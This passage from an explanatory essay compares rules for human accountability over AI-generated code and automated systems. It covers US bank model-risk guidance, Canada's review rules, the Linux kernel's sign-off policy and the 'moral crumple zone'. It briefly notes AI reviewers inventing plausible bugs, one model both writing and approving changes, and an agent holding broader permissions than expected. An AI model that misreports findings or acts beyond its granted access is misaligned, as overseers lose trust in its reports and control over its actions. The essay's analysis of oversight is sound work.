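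In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, which had been their main guidance on banks' models since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents they withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 document on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of the old guidance, "effective challenge". This is critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and get the model changed where necessary. They need relevant knowledge, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". An independent analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't get it fixed has not provided effective challenge.

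SR 11-7 generally expected the people who validate a model to be neither its developers nor its users. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The guidance still warns about conflicts of interest, such as when development and validation groups have different incentives.

The new emphasis is partly right, because two departments can share a mistaken assumption, much as students at two universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But outsiders can check who reports to whom more easily than they can judge how rigorous a review was. With less emphasis on structure, a bank may find it easier to present a lenient review as a thorough one.

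Supervisors also won't enforce the guidance directly, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about such systems, which could lead to further guidance. For now, even if a bank ran the payment service, the guidance wouldn't cover the agent, because it is generative AI, or its retry code, because it follows fixed rules without estimating anything.

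The guidance's advice on combined risk would be useful for language models anyway. It recommends that banks assess the risk of their models together as well as individually, and it lists shared assumptions, data and methods among the things that can make several models fail at once. A company that uses one model to write code and another to review it could likewise check what the two have in common.

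Canada's directive is more specific about who reviews a system. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert to review a system at levels 2 and 3. At level 4, several experts must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience, though a department can accept a mix of education and experience instead. Previous work on the system counts as a possible conflict of interest. The guide also warns departments about reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

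Independent reports preserve disagreements. At levels 2 and 3, several reviewers may combine their findings in a single report, and a reader may not learn that one of them had doubts. With two reports, the official who decides whether to launch the system can see where the experts differ.

Departments normally have to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. The guide also asks them to respond to the findings and, if they reject a recommendation, to give a reason that others can examine.

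Peer review takes place before launch, and the reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results, so later errors have to be found in other ways. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record every human override of the system and use the records to find problems. As with an engineer's refusal rate, though, the number of overrides alone wouldn't show whether officers were still checking the system's results.

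### Who signs for work a model has written

Developers contribute changes, called patches, to Linux, the core of the operating system on most web servers and Android phones. The project lets them use AI, but *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". In these tags, contributors certify under their own names that they have the right to submit the code. Whoever submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code in it, check that the code's license is compatible, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it.

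The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of senior kernel developers. They agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

Duties are separated when a maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, decides whether to accept a patch. The signature on the patch doesn't separate them, because the person who signs is the author, who used the model to produce the patch. But the signature does give the maintainer someone to question who can't answer by blaming the model.

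The policy used to require an "Assisted-by" tag as well, naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change by another developer, Christian Brauner, that shortened the entry to "LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave their developers free advertising and added little useful information. Linux kernel documentation from September uses the shorter form.

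In October, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the November version of the policy no longer requires it. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in a recent development cycle carried it, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it.

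Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that contributors need to understand their code and that the tools they use don't matter. The numbers support basing the rule on a signature. A maintainer can see whether a patch is signed, but can't reliably tell whether a model helped to write it. Amazon's reported sign-off rule would have been hard to enforce because it applied to AI-assisted changes, which reviewers can't reliably identify.

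Without the tag, a maintainer may not know which model wrote a patch. If she doesn't, she can't deliberately choose a reviewing model from a different lineage. However, the maintainers suggested that contributors explain in the cover letter how they made a patch, and a contributor could name the model there.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is an older rule of the same kind, and it requires US lawyers to sign each filing they make for a client. By presenting a filing to the court, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who files a model's invented citation therefore can't pass the responsibility to the model, or to a colleague who was supposed to check it. Bankruptcy courts have a very similar rule.

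Rule 11 also normally makes the law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks the rule. The firm sets deadlines and staffing, so sharing responsibility should give it a reason to allow time for checking. The kernel's policy makes only the submitter responsible, even if her employer gave her an hour to review code that needed a day.

### Can a model be the second check?

None of the rules in the table requires the author and reviewer to use models from different families. Other laws, contracts or industry standards may require this.

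These rules also don't let an AI review replace the required person. Article 14(5) requires two human beings, and effective challenge is the work of "individuals with the appropriate expertise". Banks can compare one model with another as part of validation, but the comparison is only evidence, which people still have to judge.

Canada's guide lets expert reviewers use generative AI if they disclose it, and departments must disclose whether they used generative AI to build the system under review. An official who reads both disclosures may find that the developers and the reviewers relied on the same model, because the guide doesn't tell them to use different ones.

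In Linux, AI review supplements human review. A program called Sashiko comments on patches on many of the project's mailing lists. Tabba (2026) writes in *Citation Needed* that it finds real bugs but also invents some in difficult parts of the kernel. An invented bug can be so plausible that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), developers now run several leading models on each patch to filter out such findings. Keeping only the findings that several models support may also discard some real defects.

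Company rules can be looser. NIST's control AC-5 lets each organization decide which duties to separate, and GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number of approvals a change requires. A company could therefore fully follow its own policy while one model both writes and approves a change.

It could prevent this by requiring a different model family, but that would be a weak safeguard. Models with different brand names can share training data, and in the benchmark results, changing families reduced shared errors only slightly. For the payment service, a better rule would look something like this:

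> A named engineer who did not request the change must approve the exact version to be released. An AI review may inform her decision but does not count as an approval. Before approving, she must see at least one lost-reply test that neither the agent nor its model wrote.

An auditor could check each part of this rule from the records, without having to decide how closely two models are related.

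### The moral crumple zone

All of these rules require someone to be named, but naming a person can end up protecting the organization instead of its customers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. She compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

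One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes partly because the plant's designers had given them misleading information. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane with unreliable readings.

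An engineer who approves agents' code could be in a similar position. Suppose her company gives her 30 changes a day and judges her by how quickly she clears them. She approves the retry code after two minutes, and it charges customers twice. Because the log contains her name, the company can report that a person approved the change and blame her for the mistake, while still benefiting from the agents' speed. After the Kiro incident, Amazon blamed "user error", although it also acknowledged that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

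Taking her name off the form would leave nobody in particular with a reason to refuse, though it might seem kinder. If five people can each approve a change and none of them will have to explain it afterward, each can assume that another has looked. Refusing also causes an immediate delay and annoys whoever wants the work done, whereas the harm from approving may appear months later and fall on customers.

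Suppose the engineer's name is on the approval, and having to answer for a fault would cause her 20 times as much trouble as refusing the change. If she considered only her own trouble, she would refuse whenever she thought the chance of having to answer for a fault was above 5%. If nobody could connect the fault to her, she would never refuse. Real engineers also care about customers and good work, so some would refuse anyway, but a company shouldn't depend on that alone.

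The same calculation shows how a company can weaken the effect of naming her. If it makes refusing ten times as much trouble, for example by requiring a meeting with her manager each time, she will approve unless she thinks the chance of a fault is above 50%. Extreme blame has the opposite effect. If a fault would be 1,000 times as bad for her as an ordinary refusal, she should refuse at a chance of 0.1%. She would then stop almost everything, and sensible engineers would avoid the job.

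### When it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible

Holding someone responsible is fair only if she could have prevented the harm. It is useful only if it makes her more likely to prevent it. To stop a defect, the engineer has to see the relevant evidence, have time to study it, recognize the problem, be willing to refuse and have the power to make her refusal stick. Each of these gives a condition for fair accountability:

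| Condition | What it means for the retry code | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She has the requirement, the bank's documentation and the exact code for release | She can check only whether the agent's account is consistent |
| Time | She has few enough changes to read each one properly | She approves most changes unread |
| Competence | She knows how the bank handles repeated requests, or can pass the change to someone who does | She reads the faulty line and thinks it is correct |
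| Protection | Refusing in good faith doesn't hurt her pay, her rating or her standing with her manager | She notices the problem and approves anyway |
| Authority | Neither the agent nor her manager can release the change after she refuses | Her objection is only advice |

All five have to be present, because strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. Suppose the engineer has full authority. She gets the relevant evidence for 90% of defective changes and has time to study it in half of those cases. She recognizes the defect in 80% of the changes she studies, and refuses 70% of the changes in which she recognizes one. She therefore stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 25%, of defective changes.

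If the company threatens her with blame, she may refuse every time she recognizes a defect, which raises the share to 36%. If it gives her enough time for every change, the share rises to about 50%. If she has no authority, the share is zero whatever the other numbers are. These numbers are invented, but a threat can only affect what she chooses to do, and she would still lack any documents or time the company hasn't given her.

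The existing rules cover these conditions unevenly. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support. Support could include time, though the article doesn't specify this. The US banking guidance covers expertise, independence and influence. A Linux contributor decides whether and when to submit a patch, so she usually has both authority and time, unless her employer sets the deadline. None of these provisions expressly protects a reviewer who refuses approval. A company can add this protection, for example by requiring a manager who overrules the reviewer to sign the approval in her own name.

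Even an engineer who has everything she needs will miss some defects, so a missed defect doesn't prove she was careless. The company should hold her responsible for doing the check, including comparing the code with the bank's documentation and recording what she found. If she did all that and still missed a defect, the company should improve the check.

Some of the conditions are outside her control, so someone else has to answer for them. Under Canada's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program, or another person named by the head of the department, is responsible for meeting the directive's requirements. An officer may make individual decisions, but the senior official is responsible for the officer's training and for testing and monitoring the system. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened this accountability.

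The company that runs the payment service could likewise record two names. The engineer would answer for her review of the retry code. The head of payments would answer for how many changes the engineer had to review that day, what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone had pressured the engineer to approve the changes. If customers paid twice and the log showed 30 approvals that day, the head of payments would have to explain why the engineer had so many changes to review.
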